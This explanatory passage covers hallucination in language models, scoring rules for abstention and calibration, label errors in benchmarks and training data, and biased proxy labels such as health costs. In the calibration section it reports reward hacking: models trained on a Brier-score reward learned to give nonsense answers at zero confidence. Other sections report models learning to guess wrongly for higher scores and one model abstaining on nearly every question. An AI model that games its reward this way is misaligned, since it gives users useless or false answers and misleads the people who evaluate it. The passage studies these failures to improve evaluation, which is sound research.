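Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and models seldom get it wrong, but other people's birthdays may appear only in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, which implies that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

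The full bound holds with 99% probability and subtracts three corrections from that share: 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and δ. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, a share of 20% implies a hallucination rate of at least about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size is 90 percentage points, so the bound gives no guarantee. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for such answers.

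Some hallucinations have a different cause. Models have often invented references, even though many web pages and reference lists mention the same real books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these facts badly, which also raises err_iiv. Their clearest example is the language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so such a model gave both the same prediction and was wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind".

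All of this concerns pretrained models. Later training can teach a model to decline questions, and a model with a search engine can look up a birthday. These changes have made hallucinations rarer but have not eliminated them.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model's best guess at a birthday has a 1% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess earns 0.01 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model with the highest possible expected score never abstains. Better information reduces the number of questions a model is unsure about, but guessing is still the best policy for the rest.

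Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to always make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
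| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9.

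Kalai and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6. One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but a model could get a calibration error of zero by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

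The survey covers what developers measure, not whether those measures change the models. Comparing the two OpenAI models doesn't show this either, because they differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained small open models with reinforcement learning. One of their datasets supplies source texts with each question, but they removed every relevant text for about a third of the questions. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, apart from a bonus for correct formatting. On the questions without relevant texts, this training cut the abstention rate of Qwen 3 (4B) from 27% to 6%, and that of Gemma 4 (E2B) from 42% to 0.3%. Accuracy rose from 11% to 21% for Qwen and from 9% to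 17% for Gemma. The models had learned to guess, and guessing had raised their scores, but about four in five of their answers were wrong.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some human exams do, and to state the deduction in the question. They call this an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the examiner sets

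L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. The hospital's cut-off for flagging a scan came from the same kind of calculation.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because no single penalty suits every use. Inventing the safe load of a lift, for example, does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If the penalty isn't stated, a model has to guess how cautious to be.

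Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave using a simple check to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the average score without and then with this check.

| Model | Nothing stated, no penalty | Penalty of 0 stated | Penalty of 1 stated |
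|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who considered only ordinary accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it reduces their wrong answers. With an open rubric, the check raised the score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

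Under the rubric for a penalty of zero, the model must always answer, so the researchers changed the method and had it pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in that case come from the second attempt, not from abstaining. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows which method a developer would choose under each scoring system, but not how a model would behave after training on the new scores.

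At penalties of 3 and 9, the ordinary answers of all four models scored below zero, so each model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

If a model abstains more under an open rubric, it may be weighing the penalty or only reacting to the mention of abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated these explanations in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less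 than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more as the threshold rises.

The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. If a model follows the rule and its estimate of its own chances stays the same, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. One model did this on up to 40% of the questions.

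Small models may be bad at estimating whether their own answers are correct, so Moon also ran a test in which the prompt supplied a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule. The model only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models adjust how often they abstain more than smaller ones do, though not reliably. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. RiskEval, another 2026 study Moon cites, found that abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty.

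Training a model to abstain at the right times is harder than training it to abstain at all. Moon fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on examples in which the correct choice between answering and abstaining depended on the stated threshold. The model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often did not match the rule used to train it.

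The studies that Moon reviews found similar problems with reinforcement learning. In one, a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better. In another, training led the model to abstain on everything.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, for the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted that probability using labelled questions, and kept the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold can never make this system answer more questions. But the adjustment may not work for new kinds of questions. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than the models did with the "I abstain" line.

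### When rewarding calibration produces wrong answers

Developers can have a model answer every question and state its confidence, instead of asking it to abstain. When Tan and colleagues used the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, as the reward, the model learned to give wrong answers with a confidence of zero.

As shown earlier, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p) for a true probability p and a report q. A weather forecaster cannot change the chance of rain, so they can reduce only the first term. A language model chooses its own answer, so it can also remove the second term by writing nonsense, which brings p down to zero. An answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected penalty of 0.21 even if the stated confidence is 70%, while nonsense with a stated confidence of zero has no penalty. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

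Adding a point for each right answer removes the problem only if the point outweighs the calibration penalty. With the ordinary Brier score, a calibrated model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never below the zero it would get for nonsense. If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 0.12 points on average by trying. If the log score replaces the ordinary Brier score, a model scores higher on average by giving up when its chance of being right is below about 65%.

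Tan and colleagues worked out general conditions on f(c), the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c), the reward for a wrong one. For calibrated confidence to be the best report, the slopes of the two functions must satisfy f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c, and this ratio must never be positive. The rewards must also never make a lower chance of being right more profitable. For a calibrated model, the expected reward changes with that chance at a rate of f(c) − g(c), so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, it is enough to check this near a confidence of zero. The Brier score alone fails because a right answer there earns −1 and a wrong one 0. Adding a point for being right raises the −1 to 0, which meets the condition. If the Brier score is doubled and the added point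 stays the same, a right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1, and the scheme fails again.

Under the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, stating a confidence of 80% amounts to answering at every threshold below 80% and abstaining at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme that meets these conditions is a weighted combination of those penalties over all thresholds, plus fixed scores for right and wrong answers. The fixed score for a right answer is at least as large as the one for a wrong answer.

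Qwen 2.5 (3B) was trained on four datasets, and its accuracy was measured on test questions from each. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA contains questions about supplied texts, and HotpotQA-Modified removes some of those texts.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
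| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% |

Combining correctness with the ordinary Brier score, which meets the conditions, reduced accuracy only slightly and made the stated confidence far more useful. On BigMath, the model trained for correctness alone reported an average confidence of 99% but was right 67% of the time. With the Brier score added, average confidence was 69% and accuracy was almost the same.

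With the doubled Brier score, the model abstained mostly on the harder questions. Its accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was lower than under the correctness reward by a relative 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. In the last training batch, all eight of its answers to one question named the same company, with a confidence of 60 or 70, while all eight answers to another question were variants of "unknown" with a confidence of zero.

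A flawed reward does not always have this effect. The doubled Brier score made almost no difference on BigMath, even on hard questions. The model got only about a third of those right, so giving up should have earned a higher reward. Tan and colleagues do not establish when the hacking appears.

Whether answering "unknown" with a confidence of zero is a failure depends on the goal. Tan and colleagues wanted the model to give its best answer to every question, so their grading counted abstentions as wrong. For uses where a wrong answer would do harm, they also show how to adjust the rewards so that abstaining is the better choice only below a chosen confidence. The doubled Brier score sets this threshold at 50%, as does a one-point penalty in an open rubric. On DeepMath-103K, however, the model trained with that score abstained on almost every question, including the easiest ones, 53% of which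 the same model answered correctly when trained for correctness alone.

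## Wrong and disputed labels

Every calculation so far has treated the label as the right answer. In practice, a label is whatever the radiologist marked or whatever an examiner wrote in the answer key. If it is wrong, the loss still pulls the model towards it. (A label can also be an accurate record of the wrong quantity, which is a separate problem.)

### How people make labels

Most labelling projects start with written criteria for each label, which annotators, the people who assign the labels, then follow. The hospital's criteria, for example, would have to specify whether a faint shadow counts as pneumonia. Several annotators may then label the same scan, and someone has to combine their answers.

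The simplest way to combine labels from several annotators is a majority vote. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistake, perhaps because the criteria are unclear about a certain kind of case.

A vote also gives a careless annotator as much influence as an expert. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the true answers. They applied the method to patient records. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and estimates how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates, and repeats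 both steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose this puts Anna's error rate at 10% and Ben's and Carla's at 40% each. Anna marks a scan "yes" and the other two mark it "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of "yes" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1. The scan probably shows pneumonia, although two of the three annotators said it didn't. But this method also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carla learned the same wrong rule, their agreement makes them look accurate, and Anna gets the high error rate.

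AI models now do some of the work of labelling data and judging other people's labels. Rad, Filom and colleagues warn in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that labels from these models can contain systematic biases as well as random errors. Because the same bias can affect every answer, asking one model five times is not equivalent to asking five independent people.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose someone flips 20% of the hospital's labels at random. In a group of identical-looking scans, 90% of which show pneumonia, the share labelled "yes" becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's output equals that share, so the model learns to output 0.74 instead of 0.9. The best answer is still "yes", and with enough scans the model makes no more mistakes than it would with perfect labels.

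In general, a true probability p becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, which is above 0.5 exactly when p is. But the outputs are no longer true probabilities. A scan with no chance of pneumonia gets 0.2, so a hospital that kept its cut-off of 0.05 would flag every scan. The equivalent cut-off is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23.

Random flips do more damage when data is scarce. If the training set contains only five scans from the 90% group, flips lower the chance that most of them are labelled "yes" from 99% to 89%. Random errors can also change the best answer if they all go in one direction. If a hurried radiologist misses 40% of pneumonias and never raises a false alarm, a group in which 70% of the scans show pneumonia has only 42% "yes" labels, and the model learns to answer "no".

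Now suppose 10 of the 50 pneumonia scans show pneumonia behind the heart, and the radiologist always marks these "no" but labels every other scan correctly. Only 1% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but if the model can recognise scans of this kind, it learns to answer "no" to all of them. More scans labelled the same way only make it more confident. If the same radiologist labels the test set, these mistakes count as correct answers.

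### An audit of 400,000 labels

RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting documents, has label errors of this systematic kind. Its 400,000 scanned pages come from documents that became public through litigation against US tobacco companies, and they are labelled with 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) surveyed 34 papers that report results on the benchmark and found that 23 used no other dataset to test document classification. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%.

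The benchmark's makers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote them. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and settled many borderline cases by frequency. For example, cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages but only 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget". Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels. The project lead reviewed every label that a volunteer had rejected or was unsure about, and a sample of the rest. Agreement between annotators on a test of 1,500 pages was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

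About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. No category fitted 5.2% of the pages, a different category was right for 3.8%, and more than one fitted 1.5%. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Most of the mistakes followed a pattern. The team changed 84% of the relabelled letters to "memo" and 87% of the relabelled invoices to "budget". The collection also contains copies of a placeholder page for missing images, usually labelled "advertisement". All 45 models that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 pages with other labels.

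A model can score 98.8% on this benchmark only by reproducing many of its labelling mistakes. The test set has 40,000 pages, of which 4,317 have a wrong label. A score of 98.8% allows the model to differ from the labels on only 480 pages, so it must match at least 3,837 of the wrong labels. Many of the mislabelled pages fit no category or more than one, but 1,166 have one clear alternative. A model that classified all 1,166 correctly could score at most 97.1%.

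Larson and Leach measured the effect directly on those 1,166 pages. LayoutLMv3, a model that reads the words, their positions and the page image, repeated the original label on 75.8% of them and gave the corrected one on 15.7%. For a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies, the figures were 56.8% and 34.6%. The simpler model scored lower on the benchmark but was right about more of these pages.

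Duplicate pages also help trained models match the original labels. At least 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, counting two completed copies of the same form as a match. The share is 82% for specifications. Models trained on the benchmark were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without a detected duplicate. The accuracy of general image models that had never trained on it changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so the remaining pages were not inherently harder.

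The other defect is the identification codes that the parties to the litigation stamped on about 92% of the pages. Documents with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category, so a model can use the codes to predict the category without relying on the documents' content. A classifier that received only features of the codes was right 69% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. Erasing the codes from the test pages cut the accuracy of Donut, a publicly available model, from 95.2% to 84.2%.

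Erasing the codes lowered the accuracy of image models by 2 to 4 points on pages that the team could assign to a single category, and by 12 to 18 points on pages that it could not. Nothing in the content of a page in the second group supports its label, but the code still helps to predict the label. After the models trained on corrected labels, erasing the codes lowered their accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

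The table shows accuracy before and after the repairs. In the "all repairs" column, the team also erased the codes and left out test pages with a detected duplicate. The last column gives accuracy on 1,002 documents from other sources, most of them much newer, after training on the original and then on the corrected labels.

| Model | Original labels | Test labels corrected | Training labels corrected too | All repairs | Other sources |
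|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (text and image) | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 83.7% → 97.2% |
| DiT (image) | 92.8% | 93.1% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 71.2% → 86.9% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% | 86.6% → 91.7% |
| Word frequencies | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 90.3% | 84.6% → 85.7% |

Some of the gain on the test set comes from leaving out 3,553 pages that the auditors could not relabel. Four general image models that had never trained on the benchmark also scored 3 to 5 points higher on the corrected test set. The corrections depend on the auditors' own criteria, and the auditors concede that the distinction between letters and memos is often unclear.

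The documents from other sources are better evidence, because the team included only clear examples of each category. LayoutLMv3 gained about 13 points on these documents, compared with only 2.7 on the benchmark's own test set. Nearly all of the 13-point gain came from handwritten pages. The model recognised 93% of the 176 handwritten pages after training on the corrected labels, up from between 16% and 31%, depending on the training run, with the original labels.

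### Errors in other benchmarks

The first broad survey of the problem came five years earlier. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample of them for the two largest datasets, and confirmed about half of the flags. By this count, the average error rate was at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10% for QuickDraw (sketches), and the rate for ImageNet was nearly 6%.

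Northcutt and colleagues examined two image benchmarks in detail and found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. LayoutLMv3 showed a similar pattern on RVL-CDIP.

The true error rates may be much higher. The program flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it tends to miss mistakes that the model has learned. When Larson and Leach tried the same technique on the RVL-CDIP test set, it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

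Wrong answer keys lower the scores of models that never trained on them, because these models lose points for correct answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six benchmarks. For the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 apparent mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading, and four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

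CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives the cleanest comparison. The reviewers repaired 29 questions, dropped one and kept the same grading method, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but only 116 of the 202 questions remained. In that benchmark and three others, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so any flawed questions it had passed stayed in. On a sixth benchmark, CritPt, its score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. It had scored 82.6% on the questions under review before anyone repaired them, which suggests that most of the difference came from the grading.

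Errors are harder to establish when labels record preferences. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched two collections of human judgements about chatbot replies for labels that conflict with those of similar examples, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the suspicious cases. In HelpSteer2, where people rated replies from 0 to 4, Gemini confirmed 18 of 70 flagged contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group. Some replies with top marks contained invented citations or wrong dates. In HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training comparisons, each between two replies, repairing or removing the flagged comparisons made the trained model only 0.5% to 0.6% more accurate at picking the preferred reply. Because an AI model confirmed the errors, some of them may be legitimate differences of opinion.

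Individual annotators also label inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked in PRISM, a widely used set of preference scores, for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. Some of the differences may be deliberate, since the prompts were not identical.

### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

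When a language model trains on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, the label is the final answer in the key. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those whose answer matches the key and 0 to the rest.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) summarises reports by two groups in 2025 that errors did little harm in this kind of training. Shao and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random and still saw large improvements.

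Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in the first group's data and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. With the help of GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4% of the examples, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had produced the wrong answers. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded for any answer in the required format. Because the wrong answers were its own, the model could easily repeat them, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. The loss of accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when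 all were.

Ordinary human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not reliably help.

The analysis by Rad and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. For a grader that makes random mistakes, they define J as the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their equations predict that if J is above zero, mistakes slow learning but do not change the final result. They also predict that the model learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is below zero. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks,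 using artificial grading errors, the change from improving to getting worse also occurred at zero. A grader that flips 20% of its verdicts accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6 and the model still learns.

A wrong answer key makes the grader reject every right answer to that problem and always accept one particular wrong answer. If 30% of the model's wrong attempts match the key, the same formula gives J = 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and training pushes the model towards the mistake. Random grading errors average out over many attempts, but an error in the key repeats on every attempt at that problem. Zhu and Kang object to the random-flip experiments on similar grounds, since real graders usually follow fixed rules.

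A wrong key does this only if the model sometimes produces the listed answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that otherwise every attempt gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. They also noticed that early in training, models improve even on problems with a wrong key, because what they learn from the other problems carries over. Their remedy is to replace the key with the model's most common answer if that answer stays the same over time and becomes more frequent.

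In an experiment with 800 problems, half of which had answer keys the model was unlikely to match, the remedy raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. The average gain across different error rates was smaller, at 3.6% to 3.9%. Yang and colleagues created all the errors artificially, and their theory assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. Where people and models share a misconception, the most common answer may be that same mistake.

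### When annotators disagree

Some inputs have no single right answer. If 60 of 100 annotators call a comment polite and 40 do not, a majority vote labels it polite, and training on that label pushes the model's probability for "polite", p, towards 1. A soft label preserves the split by setting the target to 0.6. The loss becomes −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6, for the same reason that forecasters get the best expected log score by reporting the probability they believe.

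The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H, which has more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, about 50 per image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) used these judgements to train several image networks. More recent comparisons test whether soft labels do better than majority labels when everything else stays the same.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared them on three datasets. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. On a set of politeness ratings and a selection of 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, accuracy was about the same. The models' probabilities moved closer to the annotators' answers on all three. The KL divergence, which measures the distance between the two, fell by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16%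 on the politeness ratings and 32% on the images. (The paper's summary gives 32% as the average, but its detailed results show that figure only for the images.)

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that soft labels improved calibration more than accuracy. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10H, majority labels gave 85.7% accuracy on the test images and a calibration error of 7.0%, while soft labels gave 86.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 1.9%. A third version drew one annotator's vote at random for each image on every pass through the data, and did just as well as soft labels. They prove that the expected loss is the same for randomly drawn votes and soft labels. Developers can therefore keep the information about annotators' disagreement by training on individual votes, without changing the loss function.

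Soft labels are less reliable when they are based on few votes. If one person in five would give a different answer, five votes are unanimous for the common answer about a third of the time, and the soft label then gives that answer all the weight. With five votes per image, training on votes drawn at random gave a slightly lower loss than training on soft labels (0.560 compared with 0.586, measured against the full set of human answers). This comparison used only five training runs.

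Whether to keep or remove disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If careless annotators flip 20% of their answers on clear-cut scans, a soft label of 0.8 trains the model to be less certain than a competent radiologist would be. Dawid and Skene's method suits that case because it treats disagreement as error around one true answer. When people genuinely interpret a comment differently, there may be no single true answer to recover. If all the annotators make the same mistake, as they might with pneumonia behind the heart, neither approach helps because the labels show no disagreement.

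## Labels that record something other than what is wanted

An audit can in principle detect the radiologist's mistakes, but not the problem with labels that accurately record the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital wants to know which patients have pneumonia and, to save the radiologist's time, labels a scan "yes" if the patient received antibiotics within a week. The pharmacy's records may be perfect, but some patients with pneumonia went home untreated, and some without it took antibiotics for a different infection.

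This is a proxy label, which records something measurable instead of what people want to know. As with a radiologist's systematic mistakes, neither more scans nor a test set labelled from the same pharmacy records would reveal the problem.

### Health costs as a label for medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used ranking algorithm at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get together.

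Ideally, the software would predict how much each patient would gain from the programme, but no record contains that. The health systems assumed that patients with the greatest needs would gain the most, and the developer used the cost of a patient's care over the coming year as the label for need. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

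The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, on average, than White patients with the same score.

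As a prediction of cost, the score was well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because the previous year's costs reflect the same obstacles.

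To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated swaps at the 97th percentile. Whenever a White patient just above the threshold had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

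| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best at finding patients with high values of its own label, but the differences were modest. The racial make-up of the group changed far more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling when chronic conditions replaced total cost as the label. That share is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used the patients' recorded illnesses, which a model has to predict.

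The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It counts only diagnosed illnesses, so it may miss some in the patients who see doctors least. If so, the gap in actual health was wider than the study could measure.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

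There were sensible reasons to choose cost as the label. One aim of the programme was to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A developer trying to do well in that comparison would have had no reason to notice the problem.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the label, replacing it with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

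*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* later tested a way for developers to detect such a problem earlier, by comparing the same three candidate labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions). A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. The check therefore needs little data, but someone still has to think of a better label to include in the comparison.

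### Arrests and construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the idea to software that makes decisions about people.

They distinguish validity from reliability, which means that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. In one of their examples, a model that used pupils' test scores rated a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure was unreliable. Health costs have the opposite problem. Insurers record them carefully, but the costs are a poor measure of need.

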